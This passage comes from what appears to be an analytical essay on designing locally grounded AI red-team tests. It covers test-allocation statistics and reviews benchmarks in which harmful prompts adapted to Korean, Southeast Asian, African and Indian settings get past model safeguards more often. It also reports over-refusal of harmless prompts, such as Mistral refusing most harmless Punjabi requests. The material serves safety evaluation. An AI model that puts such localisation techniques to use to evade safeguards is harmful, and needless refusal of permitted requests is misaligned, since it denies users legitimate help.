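How a red team should allocate its tests depends on their purpose. Xingyu Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, separates testing to find faults from testing to estimate how often a system will fail in use. He compares the first to driving practice, where an instructor keeps returning to the hard manoeuvres, and the second to the driving exam. In an old study of nine IBM products, about a third of the faults observed would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Fixing a hundred of these faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that appears every five years prevents 0.2. A red team that judges its work by the number of faults it finds could therefore look very productive while users experience almost as many failures as before.

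For an estimate, the organisation would want the weighted failure rate, which is each threat's share of the total priority, *w*, multiplied by the model's failure rate on that threat, *p*, and added up. With *n* tests per threat, the variance of this estimate is the sum of

w² × p(1 − p) ÷ n

over all the threats. The term p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable a single test is. It is largest when the model fails half the time and zero when it always passes or always fails. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, show that one more test reduces a threat's term by w²p(1 − p) ÷ n(n + 1), and that always adding the next test where this reduction is largest gives the best possible division. Apart from rounding, the tests end up in proportion to

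w × √(p(1 − p))

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman. If the model fails equally often on every threat, the square root is the same for each and cancels, so the number of tests for each threat is proportional to its priority. Proportional allocation is therefore the special case for someone who expects equal failure rates or has no idea how they differ.

Suppose the organisation does have some idea:

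| Threat | Expected failure rate | Equal split | By priority | Most precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dosage | 2% | 20% | 61.5% | 47.1% |
| Mobile-money fraud | 10% | 20% | 13.8% | 22.7% |
| Self-harm | 5% | 20% | 12.3% | 14.7% |
| Incitement | 5% | 20% | 11.5% | 13.8% |
| Copyright | 20% | 20% | 0.8% | 1.7% |

Allocating tests by priority improves precision modestly. With 1,000 tests, the standard error of the weighted failure rate is 0.72 percentage points under an equal split, 0.61 when tests follow priority and 0.58 under the most precise division. Following priority therefore improves precision as much as adding about 420 tests to the equal split. The saving matters if a Hausa-speaking pharmacist has to read every answer, but hardly matters if a cheap LLM judge can do it.

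The weights matter much more for the result. A plain average of the five failure rates is 8.4 percent, mainly because the model often fails the copyright tests, while the weighted rate is 4.0 percent. An evaluator could get most of that benefit by running the default tests unchanged and reweighting the results. This works only if the default covers the right threats, because a test set with no prompts about mobile money produces no results on it to reweight.

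Morikawa and colleagues' rule divides each threat's allocation by the square root of its cost per test when that cost varies between threats. If a dosage answer costs four times as much to judge as the other answers, the rule halves the number of wrong-dosage tests relative to the others.

Nobody knows the failure rates in advance, and small pilots can be misleading. If the true rate for wrong dosage is 2 percent, a pilot of ten tests will show no failures about 82 percent of the time. A rule that takes the pilot at face value would then put the failure rate at zero and run no more tests on the most important threat. Morikawa and colleagues found that such rules can do worse by more than a factor of ten.

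There are simple remedies. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) also uses pilots of ten, but adds half a success and half a failure to each, so ten correct answers out of ten count as 95.5 percent. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) guarantees every category a minimum number of tests. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds 0.75 to the square root. Since the root never exceeds 0.5, the resulting division stays fairly close to proportional. The method still saved an average of 22.9 percent of the labels that random sampling would have needed, though on tests of knowledge, reasoning and image understanding rather than safety. For a first round in Nigeria, it seems sensible to allocate tests by priority, with a minimum for every threat. The results can then guide the next round.

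A red team that wants to find faults will ignore these proportions and test wherever it suspects a weakness. Zhao points out that evaluators can still estimate the failure rate afterwards by giving less weight to kinds of input that are more common in the tests than in real use. But they have to know how often users send each kind, and nobody knows that for a clever prompt that a red teamer invented. The weighted failure rate above predicts actual harm only if the prompts for each threat resemble what people in northern Nigeria type.

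### From threat to scenario, and back again

Testers need many scenarios for each threat. For wrong dosage, they would vary the medicine, the child's age, the spelling and the mix of Hausa and English, and sometimes leave out a fact the assistant should ask for. A reply fails if someone following it would give a dangerous dose. For mobile-money fraud, one tester plays a scammer who wants a message that appears to come from a bank, and another plays a customer who receives such a message and asks whether to send the PIN. The assistant should refuse the scammer and answer the customer. If testers only played scammers, a model that refuses everything about mobile money would pass.

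Local knowledge can also show that two threats arise in the same conversation. A farm assistant has good reason to discuss pesticides, so a question from someone considering suicide may look like an ordinary question about crops. Separate tests for farming and self-harm would probably miss this overlap. An incitement scenario might involve a voice message blaming an entire community of herders for an attack on a village, because most models already refuse a general request to "write hate speech".

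The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that test results depend on how many attempts a tester gets and which tools the model can use, so the plan should also fix both. Otherwise, a higher failure rate next year could just mean that the testers made more attempts.

The organisation then uses incidents to update the scores. If a clinic reports three overdoses, the organisation should first check its logs to see whether the doses came from the assistant. If they did, it might raise the uncaught share for wrong dosage, add the questions users actually asked to the test set, and rerun them after every update. Majumdar and colleagues want this monitoring to continue while the system is in use, because users and models both change.

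A busy team also needs a way to decide which failures to fix first. *CART* (2026), an automated red-teaming method, adds up weighted scores for severity, how widely the harm spreads, how easily the failure recurs and how confident the judge is. The weights are meant to reflect the deployment. With equal weights, a failure that scores 5 for severity and 1 for spread ties with one that scores 3 for both, whereas multiplying the scores would give 5 and 9. Adding reduces the effect of a bad estimate, but it can rank a terrible failure that almost nobody will encounter above a moderate one that thousands will.

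Incident reports have the same gaps as crime records, so if the plan is revised using only these reports, it will gradually shift towards the harms that people are most willing to report.

### How European banks do it

European financial regulators already run tests in which the attack is tailored to local threats. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out the procedure for banks, insurers, payment systems and other financial firms whose failure could harm the wider economy. Authorities can choose whether to adopt it, but the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act separately requires selected firms to undergo this kind of test. They must do so at least once every three years, according to the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow.

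The process can begin with a report on threats to a country's whole financial sector, which the ECB recommends but doesn't require. A bank has up to six months to prepare once the authority notifies it. A small control team inside the bank runs the test and keeps it secret from the staff who defend the computer systems. The team lists the bank's critical functions, usually ten at most, and sets at least one "flag" for each system that supports them. A flag is an objective for the attackers, such as reaching confidential data.

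An outside threat intelligence firm then spends about four to six weeks studying who might attack this bank and what those attackers could learn about it, from leaked passwords to employees' posts on social media. The firm proposes a broad range of scenarios, and the head of the control team picks at least three, based on the attackers with the highest threat scores. One must involve a loss of service, another corrupted data and another a leak of confidential information. One of the three may be a "scenario-X", which doesn't have to draw on current intelligence and can explore an attack nobody has seen yet.

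The red team takes two or three weeks to turn the scenarios into a plan and then attacks the bank's live systems for at least twelve weeks. If it gets stuck, the bank can give it a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that it can still test the later stages of the attack. Afterwards the attackers and defenders each write a report. They then go through the attack together step by step and discuss what else could have happened. The bank writes a plan to fix the weaknesses. The bank can't pass or fail the test, but the authority's test manager can declare the test invalid if the bank or its contractors broke the rules. If they followed the rules, the manager signs an attestation so that authorities in other EU countries can accept the test instead of demanding their own.

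Several parts of this approach would suit AI testing. An outside firm gathers the threats, which makes it harder for a bank to choose only the ones it already knows how to handle. The mandatory scenarios set the kinds of harm in advance, and local intelligence supplies the details. Scenario-X allows for dangers that are not in any record. A single report on threats to health assistants in Hausa could serve dozens of small organisations that could not afford their own.

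The scheme is still weak evidence for the proposal, because it shows that regulators can require threat-led testing but not that this testing reduces break-ins at banks. It was also designed for institutions that can afford a secret test lasting most of a year. A chatbot may run on a different model by the time such a test ends, and a clinic in Kano would need a test that takes weeks.

### Catastrophes that no single site would rank highly

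A serious objection to local rankings is that they neglect rare disasters. Nobody running a farm assistant expects a user to ask for help with a biological weapon, and most victims of an attack with one would live elsewhere.

The northern Nigeria example shows how much counting only local deaths can distort priorities. Suppose each death adds 50 to a threat's severity, and the chance that a user seriously seeks help with a pathogen is one in a thousand each year. Suppose also that nothing outside the model would stop the attack, and that it would kill 10 million people, 10,000 of them in the area the assistant serves. Counting only local deaths, the priority is 0.001 × 500,000, or 500, so the threat gets 0.04 percent of the tests. In a plan of 1,000 tests, that rounds to none. Counting everyone, the priority is 500,000, and the threat would get 28 percent of the tests, more than anything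 except wrong dosage. Every other site would make the same calculation and leave the threat out, so it could go untested everywhere.

Trying to refine the estimate wouldn't solve this, because nobody has the data to tell whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in 100,000, and the global share falls from 28 percent to about 0.4 percent between those figures. Revising the plan after incidents doesn't help either. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that some harms from advanced AI could be irreversible or global, which prevents learning gradually from accidents as aviation did.

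The usual reply is to set a fixed global minimum, a set of tests that every model must take whatever the local profile contains. A percentage of each organisation's tests would be a poor way to set its size. If the organisation in Nigeria reserved 200 of its 1,000 tests and saw no failures, it could rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 1.5 percent. Ruling out rates above 1 percent takes about 300 tests without a failure, and lowering that threshold to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. These numbers assume that the prompts are a random sample of what attackers would try. A determined attacker can keep trying and needs only one success, so the minimum should also include a long search for failures by subject experts.

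Whether a model can help someone with a pathogen depends mainly on the model, so it makes sense to run most of that testing once per model, before release, rather than at every site. Repeating it at a thousand clinics would also put dangerous material in a thousand places. Each site would still need a short check, because extra training, added tools or a different language can weaken safeguards that worked in the original test. For a clinic that uses Hausa, a few hundred confidential prompts in that language, written and scored by a specialist body, might be enough, which would leave the local budget for local threats.

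Developers are the obvious candidates to run the main tests because they have the access and many of the experts. Twelve companies have published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and the law increasingly relies on them. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and developers can use their frameworks to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. But when Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, the median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

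Those scores measure what companies promise in writing, and some companies may do more in practice. But a company that sets its own minimum, runs the tests and judges the results has an interest in passing. Government institutes or independent auditors would be better placed to set the minimum and check the results, with developers providing access and doing much of the work. Countries outside the current network of institutes would also need a say, perhaps through a regional body like the one Orembo proposes for Africa.

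The minimum set of threats that every red team tests could grow back into the old global default, because every threat has somebody who considers it too important to leave to local judgement. Each addition also takes time and money from local testing. A strict entry rule would help. A threat would belong in the minimum only if most of its victims would live outside the place where the system is used and the harm would be too large and permanent to learn from afterwards. Biological weapons meet both conditions. Copyright infringement may meet the first, since many of the owners live abroad, but it fails the second because a court can still award them damages. Incitement is harder to place, since violence that starts with a rumour in one town can cross a border within days.

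## Do locally grounded tests find failures that translated tests miss?

Building a local threat profile takes more work than translating an existing test, so supporters have to show that the extra work finds something a translation would miss. They tend to make three separate claims. The first is that models fail more often when a harmful request has a local setting. The second is that local categories of harm reveal dangers that a default list leaves out. The third, and most ambitious, is that fewer people come to harm when evaluators choose what to test based on local threats. Most experiments so far concern the first claim, and their results are mixed.

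### Separating a request's aim from its setting

Testing whether the setting matters requires pairs of prompts that ask for the same harm in different settings. In *CAGE*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) describe a way to produce these pairs in bulk. They start with English prompts from six well-known red-teaming sets. Six language models sort each prompt into a category of harm, and the researchers keep only the prompts on which all six agree. A language model then rewrites each prompt so that it contains everything a request of its kind needs. A request about an illegal act, for example, must include an act and a target, and may also include a method and circumstances. The model then replaces these parts with labelled blanks. The result, which the researchers call a "semantic mold", keeps the aim of the request but none of the American details.

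The team then filled the blanks with local material. For crimes and privacy breaches, they used Korean statutes and court decisions. For prejudice and abusive language, where topics change quickly, they used software to collect what was trending on news portals and online forums. A language model wrote a natural Korean sentence around the material. The resulting benchmark, KoRSET, has 8,161 prompts in 12 categories.

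Kim and colleagues compared prompts made this way with direct translations of the same refined English prompts and with two cheaper kinds of adaptation. In one, GPT-4.1 adapted the prompts using only what it already knew about Korea. In the other, the researchers put Korean names into fixed templates. Each method supplied 1,200 prompts. These are the attack success rates (ASR), in percent, when the prompts went to the models without any further disguise:

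| Model | Translation | GPT-4.1 adaptation | Templates | CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2 | 32.4 | 31.9 | 43.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.6 | 18.5 | 16.6 | 25.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.6 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 11.9 | 18.1 | 13.9 | 23.1 |

CAGE drew the most failures from every model. The cheaper methods gained much less, and with Gemma 2 they did worse than plain translation.

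CAGE prompts are also more detailed, which might account for the difference. To test this, the team made general and detailed versions of 600 requests, in English with Western settings and in Korean with Korean ones. Adding detail raised Llama's attack success rate by 11.4 points in Korean but lowered it by 8.1 in English. Kim and colleagues conclude that detail can't be the main cause, and that Llama detects threats more easily in a familiar setting. The results for the other two models support this less well. Detail raised Gemma 2's rate in both languages, and it raised EXAONE's more in English (8.3 points) than in Korean (5.0). EXAONE specialises in Korean, so familiarity with Korean settings may have limited the increase there, but the evidence against detail as the main cause comes largely from Llama.

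They also report a 35-point "culture effect" for Llama, the gap between its failure rates on detailed Korean prompts and detailed English ones. Those prompts differ in both language and setting. Even the general prompts drew 16 points more failures in Korean than in English, so much of the effect may reflect weaker safeguards in Korean. The experiment had no English prompts about Korea, which would have helped separate the effect of language from that of setting.

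### The same requests in Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer

The safety team at Datumo, a company in Seoul, produced both CAGE and its largest follow-up, *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts* (Choi, Lim and Kim, 2026). The follow-up applied the method to four languages. For each language, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 500 translated and 500 adapted prompts from the same English originals, and local experts reviewed the adapted ones. In the adapted set, one original that disparaged Black New Yorkers became a Korean prompt about people from Gyeongsang, a Japanese one about people from Kansai, a Thai one about people from Isan and a Khmer one about Vietnamese people. GPT-4.1 judged the answers of four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

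| Language | Translated (ASR, %) | Adapted (ASR, %) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 29.1 | 38.2 | 9.1 |
| Japanese | 25.9 | 33.8 | 7.9 |
| Thai | 36.0 | 47.8 | 11.8 |
| Khmer | 51.6 | 60.1 | 8.5 |

The rate went up in all 16 combinations of language and model, by between 2.6 and 18.6 points, with a mean of 9.3. Adaptation could also change which model a buyer chooses. Gemma 3 looked safest in all four languages on the translated prompts, but Qwen 2.5 did better in Korean and Thai on the adapted ones. With 500 prompts, most of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but Qwen's lead in Thai, 33.5 percent against 40.2, probably isn't.

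The adapted prompts drew more failures in 44 of the 48 combinations of category and language. The size of the change varied a great deal, though, as these four of the 12 categories show (in percentage points):

| Category | Korean | Japanese | Thai | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information | −15.5 | +7.4 | +20.3 | +5.4 |
| Illegal activities | +21.3 | −1.5 | +6.1 | −9.2 |
| Bias and hate | +20.8 | +5.6 | +9.8 | +24.4 |
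| Privacy violations | +10.7 | +10.3 | +14.5 | +10.4 |

Choi, Lim and Kim interpret the differences as each country's distinctive risk profile, but the samples are too small to support that. The 500 prompts are spread over 12 categories, so each figure depends on about 42 pairs. If a third of the answers are unsafe, chance alone would typically shift a figure by 5 to 10 points, and the paper reports no margins of error. A rise in 44 of 48 combinations is far too consistent to be chance, but one column of this table is not enough evidence to rank Thailand's threats.

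Besides their setting, the paired prompts can differ in how completely they express the harm in their category, which GPT-4.1 scored from 0 to 5. In Japanese, the translated prompts on toxic language averaged 0.56 and the adapted ones 4.25. On sexual content, the averages were 1.43 and 4.83. A prompt that expresses little harm will rarely get a harmful answer. Attack success rose more in these two categories than in any other in Japanese, so part of the rise probably comes from clearer requests. That can't explain all of it, because Thai had the largest rise even though its two sets scored almost the same overall (4.17 and 4.31).

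### English prompts about Africa

In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the comparison missing from the Korean experiment. They faithfully translated the 100 harmful prompts in JailbreakBench, a widely used English test, into seven African languages. Two native speakers also rewrote the English prompts for African settings, using local institutions and places, and translators put the rewritten versions into the same seven languages. Because the rewritten prompts also exist in English, researchers can change the setting while keeping the language the same.

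The table gives attack success rates in percent. The last two columns average the seven African languages, or six for Grok-3.

| Model | English, original | English, adapted | African languages, translated | African languages, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 23 | 15.0 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 7 | 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Grok-3 | 26 | 34 | 29.8 | 35.8 |
| Grok-4.3 | 10 | 20 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 17 | 32.1 | 37.7 |
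| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 8 | 7.6 | 11.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 11 | 4.4 | 7.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7 | 21 | 18.3 | 22.6 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0 | 12 | 19.3 | 20.3 |

All nine models failed more often on the adapted prompts, both in English and in the African languages. This result is better evidence than the Datumo experiments because it comes from a separate team, includes much stronger models and separates the effect of the setting from the effect of the language.

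Oddly, though, the average rise was about 11 points in English and only 5 in the African languages. One possible reason is that JailbreakBench is public and in English, so developers may have trained their models to refuse its prompts. In that case, any thorough rewrite might get past the models, wherever it was set. Akinode and colleagues also acknowledge that the adapted prompts are richer than the originals, which contain few names, and that the two sets aren't strictly equivalent.

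### Changing only the names

A team at ETH Zurich compared much more closely matched pairs of prompts and got the opposite result. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) turned English prompts from two public sets into templates, translated them into up to 60 languages, and filled the blanks with either generic harmful terms or real local groups, institutions and events. Attack success rates were lower with the local terms than with the generic ones for five of seven leading open models on one set and six of seven on the other. On the first set, the rate fell from 4.2 to 2.5 percent for Gemma 4 and from 5.3 to 2.6 percent for Llama 3.3, but rose from 10.1 to 12.2 percent for the small model Apertus 8B.

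These results can be reconciled, because the Zurich team changed a few words, whereas CAGE rebuilds the scenario from statutes, court cases and news. Templates with Korean names also raised attack success much less than CAGE did, and lowered it for Gemma 2. A model may even recognise a well-known extremist group as dangerous more easily than a vague phrase. Attack success seems to rise fairly reliably with a rewrite of the whole situation, but not with a change of names alone.

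Neuwinger and colleagues still see a use for local names because they exposed different failures. When the rest of the wording stayed the same, local and generic fillings succeeded about equally often, but fewer than half of the harmful behaviours that got through with one also got through with the other. Based on their figures, roughly a quarter got through only with a local name. But they also found that testing each template with only one filling misses about half of the templates that can be broken. Two generic fillings might therefore differ just as much, so the new failures could come from making a second attempt rather than from using a local name. Testers should use several versions of each prompt anyway, and local names are a sensible way to vary them.

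Research on models' internal representations suggests that language matters more than setting. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared these representations for harmful prompts and found that literal and localised versions in the same language were close together, but both were only weakly connected to the English ones. The researchers call this strong correlational evidence and make no causal claim. The finding fits the small effect of adaptation in African languages, but not the large effect in English.

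### Twenty-five local harms for each country

All these experiments began with English lists and added local details afterwards. Choi and colleagues designed XL-SafetyBench to include local harms, such as jeonse fraud, from the start. It covers ten countries, with one language for each, and five broad categories: crime, self-harm and dangerous advice, hate, socioeconomic conflict, and political misinformation. Each category has five subcategories shared by all countries and five specific to each country, such as "go-fast" drug smuggling in France.

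Each subcategory has three harmful requests, which an attacking model disguised in three ways, making 450 attacks per country. The team tried them on ten frontier models and 27 models built for particular countries.

Across the ten frontier models, the failure rate was 45.3 percent on the local half and 44.2 percent on the shared half, a difference of 1.1 points. The difference should have been much larger if local harms slip past safeguards designed for a default list. Grok 4.20 had the largest gap, at 4.3 points, and two models did slightly better on the local half. The ten models ranked in the same order on both halves, so a buyer choosing among them would have made the same choice without the local items.

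Choi and colleagues reasonably attribute the small gap to the shared items also being local. A phishing request, for instance, named a bank or messaging app that people in that country use. The benchmark therefore has no unlocalised half to serve as a baseline. The team's choice of attacks probably narrowed the gap as well. They kept only attacks that had already worked on another model, which removed from both halves the requests that models refuse most easily.

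We therefore can't conclude from this result that local categories are unnecessary. But it is evidence against the stronger idea that models have learned to refuse little beyond the harms on the default list. It fits better with Koyejo's suggestion that models refuse different harms through a shared mechanism.

Tests with similar failure rates can also find different failures. A developer who sees that a model complies with 45 percent of shared attacks in Korean still doesn't know that it will help to forge a property registry entry. The local lists for South Korea and the United Arab Emirates both include migrant-worker abuse, but the harms differ. The Korean category concerns a permit system that supplies workers to farms and small factories, while the Emirati one concerns a sponsorship system under which many of the workers are South Asian domestic staff. A test on one would reveal little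 about a model's advice on the other. The students in PLACES, too, mostly found failures that the online contest had not. Local categories may be worth having because they show developers which faults to fix, even if they hardly affect the score.

TukaBench offers a little more evidence, with 343 new prompts on subjects that JailbreakBench doesn't cover, such as local government and regional conflicts. Models failed on these about as often as on the adapted prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 failed more often on the new prompts (13.1 percent against 8.2), and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed less often (28.8 against 35.1). But the team discarded any new prompt that GPT-5.2 trivially refused, so the failure rates on the new prompts would have been lower without that filter.

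### Dangers with nothing to refuse

The other part of XL-SafetyBench is a stronger argument for local knowledge. It consists of 100 innocent requests per country, each with a local taboo or legal risk hidden in the details. For example, a user might ask for help with a party budget and mention in passing a gift that symbolizes death. The model passes if it detects the taboo or risk.

Gemini 3.1 Pro detected buried sensitivities most often, in 76.1 percent of cases, but ranked only fifth for safety against attacks. Grok 4.20 ranked fourth for safety against attacks but detected only 25.4 percent of the sensitivities. Among the seven frontier models with private weights, the two scores had no significant correlation. The ten models recognised an average of 83.2 percent of the same sensitivities when asked about them directly, compared with 49.9 percent when they were buried, though the direct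 questions were also shorter and simpler. The models could often identify these sensitivities when asked, but failed to do so when the user hadn't raised the subject.

A translated list of attacks can't detect this problem because the right response isn't a refusal. Many of the cases are only about manners, such as red ink on name tags in South Korea, and aren't threats if a threat must have a victim. Others involve laws on insulting a monarch, blasphemy or photography, and a user who breaks them could be arrested. The models caught an average of 56.3 percent of the legal risks. For a travel assistant, that figure is probably more useful than any of the attack results.

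### Models that look safe because they are confused

Some of the 27 country-specific models had surprisingly low attack success rates, but they often gave irrelevant or incoherent replies instead of refusing. CroissantLLM, a small French model, gave unsafe answers to only 8.0 percent of the attacks, while GPT-5.4 did so for 52.9 percent of the attacks in French. But 62.9 percent of CroissantLLM's replies were irrelevant or incoherent, and only 29.1 percent were proper refusals. It scored 21.6 percent on a general knowledge test with four options per question, where guessing would average 25 percent. India's Param2 was an even clearer case, with 72.7 percent irrelevant or incoherent replies and 3.1 percent proper refusals.

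Seven of the local models had attack success rates below 35 percent, and four of these gave more irrelevant or incoherent replies than refusals. Across all 27, the attack success rate and the rate of irrelevant or incoherent replies had a correlation of −0.81. The correlation is partly arithmetic, because a reply can't be both unsafe and irrelevant. The pattern also has exceptions, such as India's larger Sarvam model, which properly refused 63.7 percent of attacks and gave almost no irrelevant replies.

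The same problem affects much better models in African languages. Akinode and colleagues separately counted off-target replies, which neither refuse nor really help. Across 16 models, moving from English to African languages raised unsafe replies only from 15.8 to 17.2 percent, but raised off-target replies from 6.1 to 20.1 percent and cut refusals from 78.1 to 62.7 percent. Misunderstanding a request for a weapon isn't a lasting safeguard, because the next version of the model may understand it. On the new prompts in Amharic, Grok-4.3 gave far fewer off-target replies than Grok-3, and its attack success rate rose from 13.1 to 18.4 percent. Off-target replies also fail to help people with honest questions.

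An evaluator should report refusals and irrelevant replies separately, and add some harmless questions in the same language. If the model can't answer those either, its low attack success rate isn't evidence that its safeguards work.

### One set of prompts in twelve languages

XL-SafetyBench pairs each country with a single language, so it can't show why the frontier models failed on more of the attacks for the Emirates (57.0 percent) than for the United States (34.5 percent). The cause could be Arabic, the Emirati threats or the quality of the attacks. Choi and colleagues want to compare countries that share a language, such as Spain, Mexico and Argentina, in future work.

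*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) kept the content the same and changed the language. Researchers wrote 500 prompts in English on South Asian subjects, including caste, religion and health rumours, and native speakers translated them into 12 languages. Ten models answered the prompts, and GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. A model's answers to the same prompt got the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8 percent of the time.

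That figure sounds worse than it is, because one odd answer out of 12 breaks the agreement. If each language independently got the usual label 84 percent of the time, all 12 would match in about 12 percent of cases. The judge's mistakes lower the figure further. Even with a perfectly consistent model, a judge that mislabelled one answer in 20 would leave full agreement at about 54 percent. On less strict measures, the researchers report majority agreement of 63.3 percent on harmful prompts and consistency of between 58 and 85 percent for individual models.

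The differences are still large enough to matter. Mistral 7B refused 61.6 percent of the harmless prompts in Punjabi. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's results are a good reason to test a system in every language people use with it, but not to give each language its own list of threats, since all 12 sets of prompts came from the same English list.

### Language models as judges

All these attack success rates depend on a language model's judgement. In XL-SafetyBench, the judge agreed with people on 82.9 percent of a sample. In TukaBench, agreement was 80 percent in Swahili but below 60 percent in Yoruba and Igbo. Choi, Lim and Kim report no human check of their judge.

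Random errors would mostly hide a real difference between translated and adapted prompts, so they can't easily explain why so many comparisons point the same way. Bias is more worrying, because a judge might rate an answer full of real place names and institutions as more harmful than a vague one, even if neither would help a criminal. To rule this out, people who know the setting would have to label both kinds of answer without seeing the judge's decisions.

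The age and size of the models also limit what we can conclude. The four-language experiment used open models that were already old when it was published, and IndicSafe included some even older ones. TukaBench reduces this concern, since adaptation also raised attack success for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8. But the better models started from low rates. In African languages, adaptation nearly doubled Opus 4.8's unsafe answers, from about 4 per 100 prompts to about 8.

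### Whether fewer people come to harm

These experiments counted unsafe answers to prompts that researchers had written, and none tested a system after deployment. They therefore provide no evidence either way on whether local priorities prevent frauds, overdoses or attacks, and a 9-point rise in attack success is not evidence of a 9-point difference in harm.

Neuwinger and colleagues come closest, with an experiment that used their prompts to train models as well as test them. On prompts kept out of training, the attack success rate fell from 15.9 to 2.0 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 21.5 to 2.9 percent for Olmo 3 7B. The training also lowered Llama's score on school mathematics problems from 84.0 to 68.5 percent and raised the share of harmless requests that Olmo refused from 2.7 to 19.8 percent.

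This shows that developers can fix the kind of failure these tests find, but it only weakly supports setting priorities locally. Only about 5 percent of the training corpus used local names, and the models improved almost as much in languages that weren't in the training data. Broad multilingual training may explain most of the improvement.

A direct test would need real deployments. A company that supplies a health assistant to several hundred clinics could randomly assign half of them a version tested and repaired using a local threat profile, and the other half a version tested and repaired on the same budget using a default list. Doctors who didn't know which version produced each conversation would then count the dangerous answers in a sample from each group. If the default version gave dangerous advice in 2 conversations out of 1,000 and the local version in 1, the doctors would have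 to read about 23,500 conversations from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if errors clustered in particular clinics. Counting injured patients instead would take a much larger trial, since many bad answers injure nobody.

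## What can no longer be compared when each deployment sets its own tests?

If a company supplies health assistants to several hundred clinics and lets each clinic write its own safety test, a lower failure rate at one clinic could mean a safer assistant or just an easier test. Two scores are comparable when a difference between them reflects a difference between the systems rather than the tests. Setting priorities locally puts this comparability at risk. How much is lost depends on what people want to compare and how comparable the default scores were.

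### Who compares what

Buyers mostly compare models. A hospital choosing between two chatbots can give both the same local test, whatever tests other hospitals use. Local priorities therefore don't make the chatbots harder for this buyer to compare, provided it can afford to run the tests. A buyer that can't has to rely on published results, which are useful only if they come from a site with similar threats.

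Regulators too compare models when they set one limit for a whole market, but they also need to compare places. If a chatbot gives dangerous answers twice as often in Khmer as in English, Cambodian officials have good reason to complain to the developer, though they may not if the Khmer test was harder.

Developers mainly compare versions of a model to check that an update hasn't made it worse. A local test can do this as long as it stays the same, but each revision of the local threat profile changes the test, so results from before and after can't be compared directly. If last year's test had ten prompts on mobile-money fraud and this year's has forty, a higher failure rate may only reflect the extra prompts.

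Researchers make all of these comparisons, usually to find causes. To learn whether safeguards weaken in languages with little digital text, for example, they have to change only the language, which they can't do if the tests also differ in setting, threats and judge.

### Two models at two sites

Suppose a bank's advice line and a clinic are choosing between the same two models and run the same fraud and medical tests on them. The bank weights the fraud tests at 0.8 and the medical tests at 0.2, and the clinic does the reverse.

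| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud tests failed | 5% | 15% |
| Medical tests failed | 20% | 8% |
| Score at the bank | 8.0% | 13.6% |
| Score at the clinic | 17.0% | 9.4% |

Model A's score at the bank is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20, or 8.0 percent. The bank should choose A and the clinic should choose B. This reversal is useful to each site, and any site can work out which model to choose, because A is better whenever fraud has more than about 55 percent of the weight.

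However, A's 8.0 percent at the bank can't be meaningfully compared with B's 9.4 percent at the clinic. Someone who saw only those two numbers might recommend A to the clinic, where it would score almost twice as badly as B. A's two scores also don't show that it behaves worse at the clinic, because it fails the same share of each kind of test at both sites.

Most real cases are harder, because sites also write their own prompts. Simula's *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist* describes a Norwegian local authority that must choose between two models to answer residents' questions and has no official test to consult. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) worked through a similar choice, comparing Borealis with Gemma 3 at four sizes on 36 Norwegian scenarios. A single language model both played the user and judged the answers. Borealis had the better overall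 score at every size, though at the smallest the gap was within the variation between repeated runs. At the largest, it failed critically in 15.3 percent of cases, against 22.8 percent for Gemma. In the scenarios about language, however, Borealis had more critical failures at three of the four sizes, by 2.5 to 3.8 points, though gaps that small on so few scenarios could be chance.

Gautam and colleagues treat any change to the scenarios, the scoring rules, the judge or the model that plays the user as a new test, whose scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. When a frontier model played the user, the safer models all scored so low that the differences between them nearly disappeared. A red team that is very good at making systems fail may therefore be a poor way to compare them.

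### When the same question is harder in one country

International school tests face a similar problem. Suppose a mathematics test for 15-year-olds in many countries includes a question about batting averages in baseball. A Japanese pupil has probably grown up with the sport, while an equally able French pupil first has to work out what a batting average is. Statisticians call this differential item functioning, which means that people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. It would show up as French pupils doing worse on this question than Japanese pupils with the same score on the rest of the test. A low French success rate alone wouldn't prove it, since French pupils might simply be worse at averages.

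A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same ability in the same way in every group, so that equally able pupils can expect equal scores wherever they live. Without it, a gap between French and Japanese scores can partly reflect pupils' familiarity with baseball rather than their ability.

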